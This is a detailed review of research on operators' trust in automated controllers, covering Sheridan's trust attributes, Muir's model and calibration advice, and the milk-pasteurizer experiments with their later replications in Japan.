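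Forecasts are harder to score in a control room than in a weather office. Weather forecasters learn every day whether it rained, but emergencies in a plant are rare and seldom alike, so researchers cannot easily find the true probability of the failures that matter most. When an operator takes over from a controller, nobody sees what the controller would have done. The operator would also have to give many probabilities, 50 for a single state of the plant if there were ten possible actions and five possible responses to each. Sheridan and Hennessy called the method ambitious and reported no trial of it with operators.

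### Seven attributes of trust

Sheridan listed seven attributes of trust in a 1988 conference paper on military command and control systems, then restated and defined them in the 2019 article on individual differences, dividing them into five properties of the machine and two of its user. The examples below describe an imaginary controller that keeps a tank of chemicals at the right temperature.

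| Attribute | Meaning | Example | Belongs to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical reliability | The automation makes few errors | It holds the right temperature on 999 days out of 1,000 | Machine |
| Usefulness | It does what matters most | It prevents overheating, even if that uses more energy | Machine |
| Robustness | It can handle variations of the task | It still works when the plant changes to a thicker liquid | Machine |
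| Understandability | Users can see how and why it acts | A display links each valve movement to a temperature reading | Machine |
| Explication of intent | Users learn what it will do next | A message appears one minute before it shuts off the steam | Machine |
| Familiarity | The user has experience with it | The operator has worked with it for five years | User |
| Dependence | The user needs it, compared with other ways of doing the task | The operator has no practical way to hold the temperature by hand | User |

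The list is more detailed than the two dimensions in the workshop report. Desirability corresponds roughly to usefulness. Predictability is not listed separately, but Sheridan argued in 2019 that it is similar to understandability, because people who understand how a machine works can predict what it will do. However, prediction doesn't always require understanding, since most people can predict what an elevator will do without knowing how its controller works.

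The division between machine and user is useful because it separates what a designer can change from what the operator brings to the job. The division is not clean, however, because understandability depends partly on the user. For example, an engineer may understand a display that confuses a new operator.

The two user attributes are also questionable signs of trust. Five years with a controller that often fails should make an operator trust it less, and an operator with no alternative may depend on a controller without trusting it. Sheridan called all seven attributes objective because researchers could in principle measure them, but how long someone has used a machine is not a measure of their trust in it.

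In *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998) included Sheridan's list among the earlier theories of what trust consists of. They objected that researchers had built their trust questionnaires on such theories rather than on data. As a first step towards a better questionnaire, they asked seven graduate students of linguistics or English to judge whether each of 138 words was related to trust. The students rated "familiarity" as unrelated, but Jian and colleagues kept the word for continuity with earlier questionnaires.

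This is weak evidence against familiarity, because experience might change how much an operator trusts a machine even if the two words have different meanings to seven language students. A better test would compare the trust of new and experienced operators of the same machine.

In the 2019 article, Sheridan said that the importance of the attributes depends entirely on the context. Reliability is critical for the mechanism that shuts down a reactor, but a customer may return a coffee maker for its gaudy design even though it works well, or because the instructions are so poorly written that they cannot get it to work. He expected the attributes to overlap, and proposed asking people to rank them and to rate how similar their meanings are. He suggested doing this separately for the users of each kind of machine, such as airline pilots or anaesthesiologists, because answers about "automation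 in general" might vary too much to mean anything.

The same article added six attributes for automation that uses artificial intelligence, adapted from the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's account of human morality. Loyalty, for example, became the degree to which a machine remembers and adapts to a user's way of working. Sheridan also suggested that a machine could keep a record of how far it should trust its user. A car could turn on its fuel warning light earlier for a driver who repeatedly let the tank run almost to empty. He described the article as a concept paper without empirical data, so the seven attributes he had first published 31 years earlier were still hypotheses for others to test.

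## Muir's model of trust in machines, 1987 to 1994

Sheridan listed attributes but did not settle how they combine into trust or how trust changes as an operator gets to know a machine. Bonnie Muir, who worked with Moray, took up both questions in a 1987 article and set out a fuller theory in 1994. She started from two theories of trust between people. The sociologist Bernard Barber had described in 1983 what people expect of those they trust. The psychologists John Rempel, John Holmes and Mark Zanna had described in 1985 how trust between close partners changes as their relationship develops.

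The publication dates are misleading about who influenced whom. Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, points out that Lee and Moray's 1992 paper already drew on Muir's framework and used her questionnaire, although Muir did not publish her full theory until two years later.

### Barber's three expectations

The broadest of Barber's expectations is persistence, the belief that the natural and moral order will continue. Barber divided it into physical, biological and social parts. A boiler operator expects water under a given pressure to boil at the same temperature as yesterday, expects people to go on living and working much as they always have, and expects colleagues to write honest entries in the log. People seldom notice these expectations, though they need them to plan a shift.

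Trust in someone's technical competence is the expectation that they can do their job. Barber included expert knowledge, technical skill and routine performance of everyday tasks in this competence. His theory covers both a patient's confidence that a surgeon will operate well and an operator's confidence that a welder's repair will hold.

The third expectation, which Barber called fiduciary responsibility, is that people will meet their obligations to others and, in certain situations, put others' interests before their own. It matters most when one side cannot check the other's actions. For example, a contractor inspecting the inside of a boiler might find a crack that the contractor's own firm caused. The operator, who cannot see inside, has to trust the contractor to report it. The contractor's competence does not ensure an honest report, since a highly skilled contractor may be the one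 best able to hide the damage.

Muir combined Barber's idea of competence with a scheme that the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen had published in 1983. Rasmussen distinguished three kinds of behaviour. Skill-based behaviour is practised and nearly automatic, like holding a plant's temperature steady. Rule-based behaviour follows a known procedure, such as a start-up sequence. Knowledge-based behaviour involves reasoning from an understanding of the system because no procedure fits, as when diagnosing an unfamiliar fault. An operator might reasonably trust a computer to control the temperature and run the start-up but not to diagnose the fault.

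### The three stages of Rempel, Holmes and Zanna

Barber's theory describes what people expect. Rempel, Holmes and Zanna focused more on the basis for those expectations, which they thought changes with experience.

In their account, trust begins with predictability. Two operators who have just started to share a shift know only what they have seen each other do. If one has opened the drain valve at the agreed moment in every start-up so far, the other expects them to do it again. This kind of trust depends on consistent behaviour and a stable environment, because a record from normal start-ups is a poor guide to an unusual one.

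Later, trust is based on dependability, a judgement about the person rather than about particular acts. People form this judgement through situations that involve some risk. If a pipe bursts and one operator stays to close the valves, the other may conclude that their partner is reliable, and will then expect the same in tasks the two have never done together.

Faith comes last and concerns a future that can't be predicted from past behaviour. Rempel and colleagues described it as an emotional security that lets people "go beyond the available evidence". If the company announces that it will dismiss one of the two operators, each has a new reason to blame the other for mistakes. An operator who still expects honest treatment has faith in the partner's motives, because nothing in their time together has tested those motives in this way.

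Muir adapted each of these ideas to machines. Predictability became the perceived consistency of a machine's actions in a given situation. Dependability became how far an operator can rely on the machine as a whole, not just on particular parts. Faith became the expectation that the machine will perform in future situations for which its past behaviour gives no direct evidence. She expected operators' trust in an unfamiliar machine to develop in the same order as trust between partners.

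### Crossing the two theories

Barber's theory describes the content of trust and the other theory describes its grounds, so a person can hold each of Barber's expectations on any of the three grounds. Muir set out these combinations in a table in 1994, with persistence split into its three parts. The version below paraphrases the table as Jieun Lee reproduces it. In the table, "it" can refer to a machine or a person.

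| Expectation | Predictability (of acts) | Dependability (of dispositions) | Faith (in motives) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence: physical | Events follow natural laws | Nature is lawful | Natural laws will not change |
| Persistence: biological | Human life has survived | Human survival is lawful | Human life will survive |
| Persistence: moral and social | People and computers act decently | People and computers are decent by nature | People and computers will go on being decent |
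| Technical competence | Its behaviour is predictable | It has a dependable nature | It will go on being dependable |
| Responsibility | Its behaviour is consistently responsible | It has a responsible nature | It will go on being responsible |

A controller that keeps the water in a boiler at the right level can illustrate the row for competence. A new operator sees the level return to its set point after each disturbance and expects the same next time. Months later, the operator has forgotten most of these occasions and thinks of the controller as a good one. When managers run the boiler harder than ever before, the operator expects the controller to cope, although nobody has seen it do so under those conditions.

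An example for the responsibility row must involve two conflicting aims. Whenever the water falls too low, the controller shuts off the burner, which protects the crew but reduces output. The operator first learns to expect these shutdowns, then regards the controller as putting safety before output, and finally expects it to do so in a new kind of emergency.

The rows for persistence cover the operator's background assumptions. The operator has seen water expand when heated, takes this to be a law of nature, and assumes it will hold tomorrow, so that a reading on the level gauge will mean the same then as it does today. The biological row applies the same reasoning to the survival of the people who run the boiler and use its steam. In the moral row, the operator has found colleagues' log entries and the computer's readings honest, regards both as honest sources, and expects them to remain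 so.

The expectations in the physical and biological rows are probably necessary for trust, but they can explain very little about operators' choices because they hardly vary from one machine to the next. An operator who trusts one controller and distrusts another holds the same beliefs about physics in both cases.

Another reason to doubt the cell for competence and predictability is that a rating of predictability could refer to either a good controller or a consistently mediocre one. The members of the 1983 workshop had avoided this problem by treating predictable and desirable results separately.

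### From the table to an equation

Muir's 1987 model expressed overall trust as a combination of Barber's three expectations and the interactions between them. It can be written in this form:

T = b₀ + b₁P + b₂C + b₃R + (terms for the interactions)

T is an operator's overall trust in a machine. P, C and R are the operator's ratings of the machine's persistence, competence and responsibility, and each b is a weight that researchers have to estimate. An interaction term multiplies two or more ratings, as in C × R.

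The interactions determine whether one good quality can make up for the lack of another. Suppose an operator rates a controller 10 out of 10 for competence (C) but zero for responsibility (R), because managers have set it to ignore safety limits when orders are late. If trust were the average of C and R, this controller would score 5, the same as one rated 5 for both qualities. If trust were C × R divided by 10, the first controller would score zero and the second 2.5. Multiplying seems more realistic in this case, but only operators' ratings can show which formula better describes their trust.

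To test the equation, researchers ask operators to rate a machine on each quality and then to rate their overall trust in it. They use a statistical method called regression to find the weights with which the separate ratings best predict the overall one. This lets them test two of Muir's predictions. The first is that competence should account for trust in machines better than responsibility does. The second is that the best predictor of overall trust should change with experience, from predictability to dependability and then to faith.

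Jian and colleagues describe the version of the model in Muir and Moray's later experiments as a simple sum of six components: predictability, dependability, faith, competence, responsibility and reliability. A sum is easier to estimate, but it treats Barber's expectations and the three grounds for holding them as separate terms, although in the table each expectation can rest on any of the grounds. The components also overlap. If every operator who rates a controller as reliable also rates it as dependable, regression cannot determine which of the two matters. Operators who like a controller may also rate it highly on everything, in which case their trust would cause the ratings that are supposed to explain it.

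### Trusting and distrusting good and bad machines

The equation concerns how much operators trust a machine. Muir treated the separate question of whether they should trust it as a matter of calibration. Lee and See cite her 1987 article as one of the sources of the term "calibration" in this field.

An operator may trust or distrust a machine, and the machine may be good or bad, so there are four combinations. Operators who trust a good machine benefit from it. If they distrust it, they lose that benefit and do unnecessary work by hand. If they trust a bad machine, its failures spoil the product or endanger people. Operators are right to distrust a bad machine and take over from it, and a designer who persuaded them to trust it would make matters worse.

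Whether a machine is good enough to use depends on the alternative. An operator might run two production lines, each of which can run automatically or by hand. By hand, the operator succeeds in 85 of 100 runs on either line and knows it. Controller A, on the first line, succeeds in 95 of 100 runs, and controller B, on the second, in 70. With 100 runs on each line, the operator's choices lead to the following results.

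| | Operator knows the true rates | Operator believes both succeed in 80 | Operator believes both succeed in 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line with controller A | Automatic: 95 | By hand: 85 | Automatic: 95 |
| Line with controller B | By hand: 85 | By hand: 85 | Automatic: 70 |
| Successes in 200 runs | 180 | 170 | 165 |

An operator who believes that both controllers succeed in 80 runs works by hand on both lines and loses ten successes on the first. An operator who believes that both succeed in 90 runs leaves them on and loses 15 successes on the second line.

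Both operators also make harmless errors. The operator who expects 80 successes in 100 runs overestimates B by ten, but still correctly chooses manual control, which succeeds in 85. The operator who expects 90 slightly underestimates A but still uses it. An error in trust changes the choice only if the operator wrongly places the controller's success rate above or below their own. Believing that B succeeds in 84 runs therefore does no harm, but believing that it succeeds in 86 does as much harm as believing that it never fails.

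Neither operator can tell A from B, which would matter even more if both controllers could run the same line. The operator who believes the figure is 90 would then have no reason to prefer either. Choosing by coin toss would average 82.5 successes in 100 runs, fewer than working by hand.

The example assumes that operators judge their own skill correctly, but their self-confidence, which Lee and Moray later studied, can also be wrong. It also treats reliance as all or nothing. An operator who left B on but watched it closely, and rescued 20 of its 30 failed runs, would succeed 90 times and do better than by hand, as long as the checking did not take too much time from other work.

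### Muir's advice on correcting poor calibration

Muir made four recommendations in a 1987 article, which Ingram (2023) summarises in *Calibrating Trust Between Humans and Artificial Intelligence Systems*. One is to help people perceive how trustworthy a machine is, by training them in how it works and designing it so that they can follow its decisions. In the example, a display with a separate record for each controller would soon correct the belief that A and B are equally good. A single figure for "automatic control" would show 165 successes in 200 runs and hide the difference.

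Muir also advised designers to try to change the standard a machine must meet before people trust it. An operator who expects perfection may reject controller A after its first mistake, even though A fails a third as often as the operator does. Telling people how reliable the machine is and what its limits are gives them more realistic expectations.

Knowing a controller's limits can be more useful than knowing its overall success rate. Suppose that B succeeds in all 65 runs with a thin liquid but in only five of the 35 runs with a thick one. An operator who knows this can leave B on for the thin liquid and work by hand for the thick one. If manual control succeeds 85 percent of the time with either liquid, about 95 of the 100 runs will succeed. Used this way, B is as useful as A, even though it looked worse than manual control.

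Muir also recommended giving the operator much more authority than the machine over decisions about the task, including how to divide the work between them. Without that authority, good calibration has no effect on reliance. An operator may know that B fails with thick liquids, but if company rules require automatic control, the failures will continue.

Finally, designers and trainers should find out why a person's trust is wrong and correct that cause. Two operators may both underrate A for different reasons. If one remembers A's faults from the week engineers installed it, recent records should help. If the other thinks A uses the same faulty sensor as B, a diagram of the sensors would be more useful, and more practice with A might change nothing.

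According to Ingram, Muir added in 1994 that organisations should introduce automatic systems carefully and limit errors during early use. She warned that distrust can be particularly hard to overcome when a machine that people used to trust has failed. Distrust might last because an operator who has switched a controller off no longer sees it succeed, and so may not notice even a complete repair.

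Following this advice may also lead operators to trust a machine too much. If engineers keep every fault away from new operators, the operators will see the machine perform better than it normally does. Avoiding needless faults during the introduction, but including a few realistic ones and explaining each, would protect trust without inflating it.

### Whether people can trust a machine as they trust a person

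Responsibility is the hardest part of Muir's model to defend. For Barber, acting responsibly means putting someone else's interests before one's own. A boiler controller has no interests to set aside and no motives for an operator to have faith in.

A possible reply is that operators who call a machine responsible mean the people who built it. Muir's definition of responsibility allows for this, since Jieun Lee summarizes it as the expectation that human motives are reliable. Ingram collects several later arguments that make a similar point. Culley and Madhavan wrote in 2013 that a system reflects the abilities, biases and limitations of its human designers. Celmer and colleagues suggested in 2018 that trust in a mass-produced machine may need to be understood in the context of the brand that designed it. Parasuraman and Riley had argued in 1997 that automation can reduce operators' errors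 but allow designers' errors in their place.

This reply fits some cases better than others. Suppose a plant has two identical pumps from the same manufacturer and one begins to leak. The operator will now trust that pump less than the other, and opinions about the designer cannot explain the difference, because both pumps have the same designer. But if an emergency cooling system has never had to run, an operator's expectations of it must rest largely on trust in the people who designed, tested and maintained it. Trust in designers therefore matters most when operators have little experience of the machine itself, which is when Muir would speak of faith.

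People treat machines as responsible in one sense, because they blame them. Ingram describes an experiment by Furlough and colleagues (2019) in which people read about tasks that humans and robots had failed at together. They tended to assign more of the blame to a robot if the description called it autonomous. Blaming a machine does not make it able to accept an obligation, but R in Muir's equation is an operator's rating, so it can affect trust even if the operator is mistaken about what machines are.

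Lee and See defend the comparison with trust between people in a similar way, by citing evidence that people respond to computers socially. In some of this research, software that used phrases such as "You should definitely do this" appealed more to dominant users, while submissive users tended to prefer "Perhaps you should do this". People are much more likely to react this way to a program that gives advice in sentences than to a valve controller, so the evidence applies only loosely to the plants Muir had in mind. Lee and See also define trust in a way that does not require the trusted party to have motives, as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. The agent can be a person or an automatic system.

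Jian and colleagues objected that researchers had borrowed concepts from the study of trust between people without evidence that trust in machines was the same thing. They asked 120 members of a university community to rate how closely 96 words were related to trust or distrust. Some rated the words for trust between people, some for trust in automated systems and some for trust in general. The words that people associated with trust were similar in all three cases. Words rated high for trust were rated low for distrust, with a correlation of −0.95 for automated systems, which supports Muir's treatment of the two as opposites.

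These results show that people use much the same vocabulary for machines and for other people, but not that trust arises or breaks down in the same way. A person can call both a friend and a ladder "reliable" and react quite differently when the friend fails them than when the ladder does.

Other research that Ingram reviews did find differences. Madhavan and Wiegmann argued in 2007 that people expect machines to be more consistent than human advisers but less able to adapt when the situation changes. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues reported in 2015 that people who saw a forecasting algorithm make an error lost confidence in it more readily than in a human forecaster who made the same error. If operators in a plant react similarly, the same drop in perceived competence should reduce trust in an automatic controller more than trust in a colleague. Muir's equation could account for this by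 using different weights for machines and people, but weights estimated for one could not then be used for the other.

Trust between people is also often mutual. Ingram cites Jones and George, who suggested in 1998 that both sides need confidence in each other's values. A conventional controller cannot trust its operator, so the operator's trust cannot grow in response to being trusted. This particularly weakens the case for applying the three stages to machines, since Rempel, Holmes and Zanna based them on close relationships in which both partners become more involved over time.

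Trust in a machine also starts under different circumstances from trust in a person. Two people can get to know each other before much depends on it, but a new operator may have to use a controller on the first day, with only the trainers' and the manufacturer's word for how well it works. This early trust is closer to faith than to predictability, although Muir had placed faith last. Muir and Moray (1996) tested the model on a simulated plant in *Trust in automation. Part II*. They concluded that theories of trust between people capture some important aspects of trust in machines, and that operators' ratings depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed.

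## Muir's pasteurizer experiments and their replications, 1989 to 2022

To test her model, Muir needed a machine whose performance she could vary and that operators could choose not to use. For her 1989 doctoral thesis, she used a simulated milk pasteurization plant. In 1996, she and Moray published two experiments with it in *Trust in automation. Part II*. *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems*, a literature review for European air traffic management, dates the start of empirical research on trust in automation to Muir's doctoral work.

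Other researchers cited the results for decades, but hardly anyone repeated the experiments. In 2018 a team that included Jieun Lee set out to repeat them with a reprogrammed copy of the plant. The team reproduced some of the findings but failed to reproduce others, including the best-known one.

### A session at the milk plant

In the copy that Jieun Lee describes, raw milk flows into a main vat, and a pump moves it to a heater, where steam warms it. A three-way valve then sorts the milk by temperature. Milk between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius enters the output vat as finished product. Colder milk returns to the main vat, and hotter milk burns and goes to waste.

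The operator runs the heater entirely by hand, setting the steam's flow and temperature. The pump has a manual mode, in which the operator types in a target flow, and an automatic mode, in which a controller adjusts the flow to match the milk coming in.

If milk enters at 20 litres a second and the pump moves it on at the same rate, the main vat stays at about 500 litres, the experimenter's target. If the operator raises the pump to 30 litres a second, each litre picks up less heat and may leave the heater too cold, so the operator has to add steam. If the operator later slows the pump and forgets to cut the steam, the milk burns. At the higher pump rate, the vat also loses up to 10 litres a second. If it runs dry, the plant crashes and the run ends, although an empty vat did not cause a crash during training.

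The score is the percentage of milk leaving the main vat that ends up pasteurized. An operator who pumps 1,000 litres, burns 40 and sends 30 back cold scores 93%.

The experimenters put the faults in the pump and its gauge. The pump could deliver exactly the flow requested, always deliver 10 percent more, or vary at random around the request with a standard deviation of 2 percent. The gauge could read correctly, always read 10 percent high, or vary at random. Combining the three kinds of pump with the three kinds of gauge made nine versions of the plant, and every operator ran all nine. The operators knew that equipment problems might make some versions harder to run, but not what the problems were.

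Operators could easily confuse these faults. If they asked for 20 litres a second and the gauge showed 22, either the pump was delivering too much or the gauge was reading too high. They could tell which by checking the level in the main vat, which would fall in the first case and hold steady in the second. Once operators had identified a pump that always delivered 10 percent too much, they could ask for about 18 litres to get 20. They could not correct a random error this way, but it was usually much smaller.

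### The operators and their questionnaire

The operators in the original study were six male engineering students, who could earn a bonus. They trained for at least seven sessions, continuing until their scores averaged 80 percent. They then completed four runs in each of the nine versions, or 36 in all.

After every run in the replication, operators filled in a translation of Muir and Moray's questionnaire. They answered each question by marking a line 100 millimetres long, which ran from "none at all" or "not at all" to "extremely high". The main questions, in paraphrase, were these:

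| Quality | What the operator rated |
|---|---|
| Competence | How far the pump works properly and produces the flow requested |
| Responsibility | How far it performs the task it was designed for and maintains the volume in the system |
| Reliability over time | How far it responds alike to similar circumstances at different times |
| Predictability | How far its behaviour can be predicted from moment to moment |
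| Dependability | How far the operator can count on it to do its job |
| Faith | How far it will cope with other states of the system in future |
| Overall trust | How far the operator trusts the pump |

Operators also rated their trust in the pump's response and in its display separately.

The wording of the questions affects how to interpret the results. Responsibility here means doing a job within the plant, which is close to competence and lacks the moral sense Barber gave the word. The dependability question is even closer to overall trust. If trust is the expectation that a machine will do its job, asking whether operators can count on the pump to do its job is almost the same as asking whether they trust it.

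### What lowered trust, and what operators did about it

In Muir and Moray's experiments, operators' trust in the automation followed how competent they perceived it to be. Any sign of incompetence lowered their trust, even if it didn't affect the plant's overall performance. A gauge that reads slightly high could be such a fault, because it doesn't spoil any milk if the operator allows for the error.

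Losing some trust over a harmless fault can be sensible, because an operator who cannot explain an error has no assurance that it will stay small. The loss is miscalibrated only if it exceeds what the risk warrants. A rating on a 100-millimetre line cannot show whether it does, because nobody knows what rating a pump with a given fault deserves.

According to Jieun Lee's summary of the original results, operators trusted the exact pump most, the pump with a constant error less, and the pump with a random error least. They ranked the three gauges the same way. If the original faults were the same size as those in the replication, a constant error of 10 percent reduced trust in the pump less than a random error of about 2 percent. The members of the 1983 workshop had expected something similar, writing that operators prefer trouble they can predict.

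Operators who distrusted one function of an automatic component came to trust another of its functions less, but their distrust did not spread to a separate automatic component in the same plant or to other systems. The separate component was probably the three-way valve, since Jieun Lee notes that the original study found no significant effect on ratings of the valve.

Distrust that spreads from one part of the system to another may reflect either guilt by association or sound reasoning. An operator who asks for 20 and sees 22 on the gauge can't tell whether the pump or the gauge is wrong, and so has good reason to trust both a little less. The same reading is no evidence about whether the valve sends hot and cold milk to the right places. Researchers could separate the two explanations by telling operators which part was faulty. If operators still trusted the other part less, they would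 be generalising without a reason.

Muir and Moray also reported a high positive correlation between operators' trust in the automation and their use of it. Operators used the automation when they trusted it and did the job by hand when they distrusted it. They also monitored the automation less when they trusted it more, as in John Lee's thesis.

These correlations do not show whether distrust led people to look more often. People who look more often also find more faults, and may trust the machine less as a result. According to Jieun Lee, the original operators used the automatic pump only about 12 percent of the time.

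### Why faith seemed to come first

The results reversed the order of stages that Muir had expected. Early in training, operators' ratings of faith best predicted their overall trust. Dependability later became the best predictor, followed by predictability.

To find this order, the researchers used regression to see which of the three ratings best predicted overall trust at each of three points: the first training session, the last training session and the last run in the version of the plant without faults.

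The best predictor of trust is the rating that varies most closely with trust across operators, whether or not that rating is high. Suppose four new operators rate the pump's predictability at 70, 72, 69 and 71, their faith in it at 30, 50, 70 and 90, and their overall trust at 35, 52, 66 and 88. Faith predicts their trust almost perfectly, while predictability hardly predicts it at all, even though all four consider the pump fairly predictable.

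This suggests a reason faith might come first. New operators have all watched the same pump for the same short time, so they may largely agree on what it has done. Their trust differs because they differ in how hopeful they are about what it will do next.

Muir's theory describes how one person's trust changes with experience, but the regressions compare different people at one moment. Faith could therefore be the best predictor in the first session even if no operator's trust was based first on faith and later on something else. A direct test would follow each operator through many runs and check which rating changed just before that person's trust did.

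According to Jieun Lee, the finding still influenced the three bases of trust that Lee and See later proposed. These are purpose (what the automation is for), process (how it works) and performance (what it does), and they correspond roughly to faith, dependability and predictability.

### Repeating the experiment in Japan

The researchers who repeated the study expected to confirm it. In their plan for the replication, *Revisiting Trust in Machines*, they predicted that faith would be the best predictor of trust early on, followed by dependability and then predictability. Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021) reported in *Revisiting human-machine trust* that dependability was the best predictor throughout. The team had predicted a different result in writing, so it is unlikely to have steered the analysis towards this one.

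Jieun Lee reports that the participants were twelve male students at the University of Tsukuba, seven of them from engineering. They received a flat fee for each session and no bonus. Training took 8 to 17 sessions, with an average of 9.7. The team excluded the data of three students who let the main vat run dry during the experiment. That left nine operators, one fewer than the team had calculated it needed for a good chance of detecting a link between faith and early trust.

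The team added a measurement just after operators had first tried the automatic pump. Dependability ratings accounted for 90 percent of the variation in trust at that point, compared with 45 percent for faith and 42 percent for predictability. Dependability also accounted for the most variation at the three later points.

However, the ratings overlapped heavily. When Jieun Lee removed dependability from the analysis, predictability and faith together accounted for 84 percent of the variation after the first training session and 76 percent in the plant without faults. The other two questions therefore covered much of what the dependability question measured.

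Long, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?*, reported two further experiments on the reprogrammed plant, the second with engineering students like those in the original study. In both, dependability was the best early predictor of trust, and predictability and faith became more important later. This order differs from both the one Muir predicted and the one she and Moray found.

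Jieun Lee's thesis appears to describe the experiment with engineering students. Six women and six men took part, and the analysis excluded two who crashed the plant. Each participant completed only one run in each version of the plant. Participants could stop training when they reached 80 percent or after seven sessions, so they averaged only four and a half sessions.

| | Original study | 2021 replication | Engineering students |
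|---|---|---|---|
| Operators analysed | 6 men | 9 men | 10 of 12 (6 women, 6 men) |
| Bonus for performance | Yes | No | No |
| Runs in each version of the plant | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Average score | 97.3 | 93.6 | 87.5 |
| Time with the pump on automatic | 12% | 64% | 27% |
| Best predictor of trust | Faith, then dependability, then predictability | Dependability throughout | Dependability, except faith at the end of training |

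Among the engineering students, faith accounted for 72 percent of the variation in trust at the end of training and dependability for 24 percent. In the experiment itself, dependability again accounted for more of the variation than faith. Jieun Lee suggests that faith may matter more when operators feel they understand the whole plant. That is possible, but with ten people a single reversal could easily be due to chance.

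### What else the replications found

Muir and Moray also concluded that small faults damage trust, and both Japanese samples support this. A gauge with random errors lowered average overall trust in the pump from 83 to 75 in the 2021 replication and from 84 to 75 among the engineering students.

Unlike in the original study, pump faults had no clear effect on overall trust in either sample. Yet the pump that always delivered 10 percent too much reduced the engineering students' scores from about 90 to 84. In the 2021 replication, operators scored about 91 with that pump and 95 with the randomly varying one. Operators thus lost trust when the gauge jumped about, but their trust did not measurably fall with the pump fault that lost them the most milk.

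The engineering students' distrust also spread from one function to another. A randomly varying gauge lowered their trust in the pump's response from 81 to 69, and a pump with a constant error lowered their trust in the display from 71 to 64. The 2021 replication found no such spread. Nine of its twelve operators noticed that something was wrong, but they could not say how pump errors differed from gauge errors.

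Muir and Moray's strongest practical claim, that trust correlates with use, had weaker support. The correlation between overall trust and time on automatic was 0.31 in the 2021 replication. Among the engineering students it was 0.09, indistinguishable from zero. Both are well below a high positive correlation.

Part of the reason may be that many operators never switched between manual and automatic control. In the 2021 replication, three operators ran the pump only by hand and another three only on automatic. Their trust could change from one version of the plant to the next without affecting their reliance. This still counts against using trust ratings to predict who will use a machine, because people with settled habits are common outside the laboratory too.

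The replications also differed from the original on competence. In the 2021 data, ratings of responsibility accounted for 76 percent of the variation in trust and ratings of competence for 62 percent. The findings conflict less than they seem to, because both questions ask whether the pump does its work, and operators' answers to them had a correlation of 0.79.

The small difference between the questions may still explain the result. Competence was the better predictor for the three operators who always worked by hand, and responsibility was the better predictor for the three who always used automatic. An operator working by hand types in a target flow and wants the pump to deliver it, which the competence question covers. When the pump is on automatic, the operator wants the vat to stay at the right level, which the responsibility question covers.

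### Explanations for the different order

Jieun Lee first considers the thirty years between the studies, since automation was much rarer in the 1980s and people who have grown up with it may approach a new machine differently. Operators in the 2021 replication did use automatic control more than five times as much as those in the original study.

The engineering students' results count against this explanation. The students belonged to the same generation as the operators in the 2021 replication but left the pump on automatic only 27 percent of the time, so age and era cannot account for most of the difference in use. Dependability was also the best early predictor in both groups, even though the operators used automatic control more than twice as much as the students. Heavy reliance on the automatic pump therefore probably does not explain why dependability was important.

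Another suggestion is that the replication's operators found manual control hard and lacked confidence in themselves, so they cared most about whether they could count on the pump. Nine of the twelve engineering students said after first using the automatic pump that they had no confidence that they fully understood it. But self-confidence did not sharply distinguish users from non-users. Operators used automatic control 31 percent of the time where their trust was higher than their self-confidence, and 25 percent of the time where it was lower.

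Culture may also play a part. The original study took place in Canada and both experiments in Jieun Lee's thesis took place in Japan. Jieun Lee cites research by Toshio and Midori Yamagishi that found lower general trust in other people among Japanese than among Americans. But lower trust would not by itself change which rating predicts it best. The questionnaire's translation is a more direct possible explanation, because a slight shift in the meaning of "count on" or "cope" could bring one question closer to "trust" and move another further from it.

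The two plants also differed. Jieun Lee's team set the normal pump rate at 20 litres a second, following a table of sample values in the original paper, but a picture of the original display showed 80. At 80 litres a second, a 10 percent error is 8 litres a second instead of 2. Larger errors would have been easier to see, which may be why the original operators could tell the faults apart and those in the replications could not. This is a good explanation for the weak effects of pump faults in the replications, but a weaker one for the order of the predictors, because that order comes from training and from the plant without faults.

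The bonus is harder to dismiss, since the original operators had money at stake and the later ones did not. Faith concerns situations operators have not yet met, and it might matter more to people who stand to lose something. Jieun Lee makes a related point about real work. Balfe and colleagues (2018) studied professional rail operators, who are accountable for the results, and found that predictability was an important part of their trust.

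However, chance alone may explain the difference. If each original operator gave one set of ratings at each of the three moments, every ranking was based on six sets. With six people, an observed correlation of 0.8 is compatible with a true value from about zero to 0.98. One student's unusual ratings could change the order of three such correlations.

Nine people is also a small sample. By a similar rough calculation, the correlation between dependability and trust after operators first used the automatic pump could be anywhere from 0.77 to 0.99, and the correlation between faith and trust anywhere from 0.01 to 0.92. The three later measurements came from the same nine people, so they add less evidence than they seem to. But Long and colleagues found in two more experiments that, early on, dependability was more closely related to trust than faith was, so chance is a more plausible explanation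 for the original result than for all the later ones.

Jieun Lee also asked drivers in a simulated, partly automated car about the same three qualities, and dependability again best predicted their initial trust, so the result is not limited to milk plants. It could still come from the questionnaire, since a question that nearly repeats the definition of trust should predict trust well in any machine. But the English version had the same overlap, and there faith best predicted initial trust. Overall, the faith-first order has little support, and nobody has yet shown that dependability is a separate stage of trust.

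### How far ratings from a few students can go

The small number of operators weakens some findings more than others. Each operator worked with both good and bad gauges, so researchers could compare the same person's trust in each, and any general tendency to give high or low ratings cancels out. The ranking of the predictors, however, depends on differences between people, which a handful of student operators cannot show reliably.

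The correlation of 0.31 between trust and use comes from 324 sets of ratings, but nine operators produced them, 36 each. A standard significance test that treats the sets as 324 independent observations makes the result look much more certain than it is.

Trust ratings are also hard to interpret. *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems* describes trust as an internal state that researchers have to infer, most commonly from what people say about it. After their first run with the automatic pump, seven of eleven engineering students said that getting a high score mattered most to their trust in it. But the score also depended on the heater, which they ran by hand, so some of them may have rated the pump lower because of milk they had burnt themselves.

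Muir and Moray's questionnaire was also among those that Jian and colleagues criticised for being based on theory. Using a tested questionnaire instead helps only if researchers leave it unchanged. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025), which examines how researchers have used one popular trust scale, warns that altering parts of a validated survey can easily undermine it.

Nobody seems to have published another replication of the pasteurizer experiments in 2025 or 2026. The replication atlas of FORRT, an organisation that promotes reproducible research, lists only the 2021 study and records its outcome as "failed". That label is fair for the order of the predictors but too harsh for the effect of small faults. A more useful test would expose several dozen operators, preferably people who supervise machines for a living, to the original faults at the original pump rate, and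 offer half of them a bonus.

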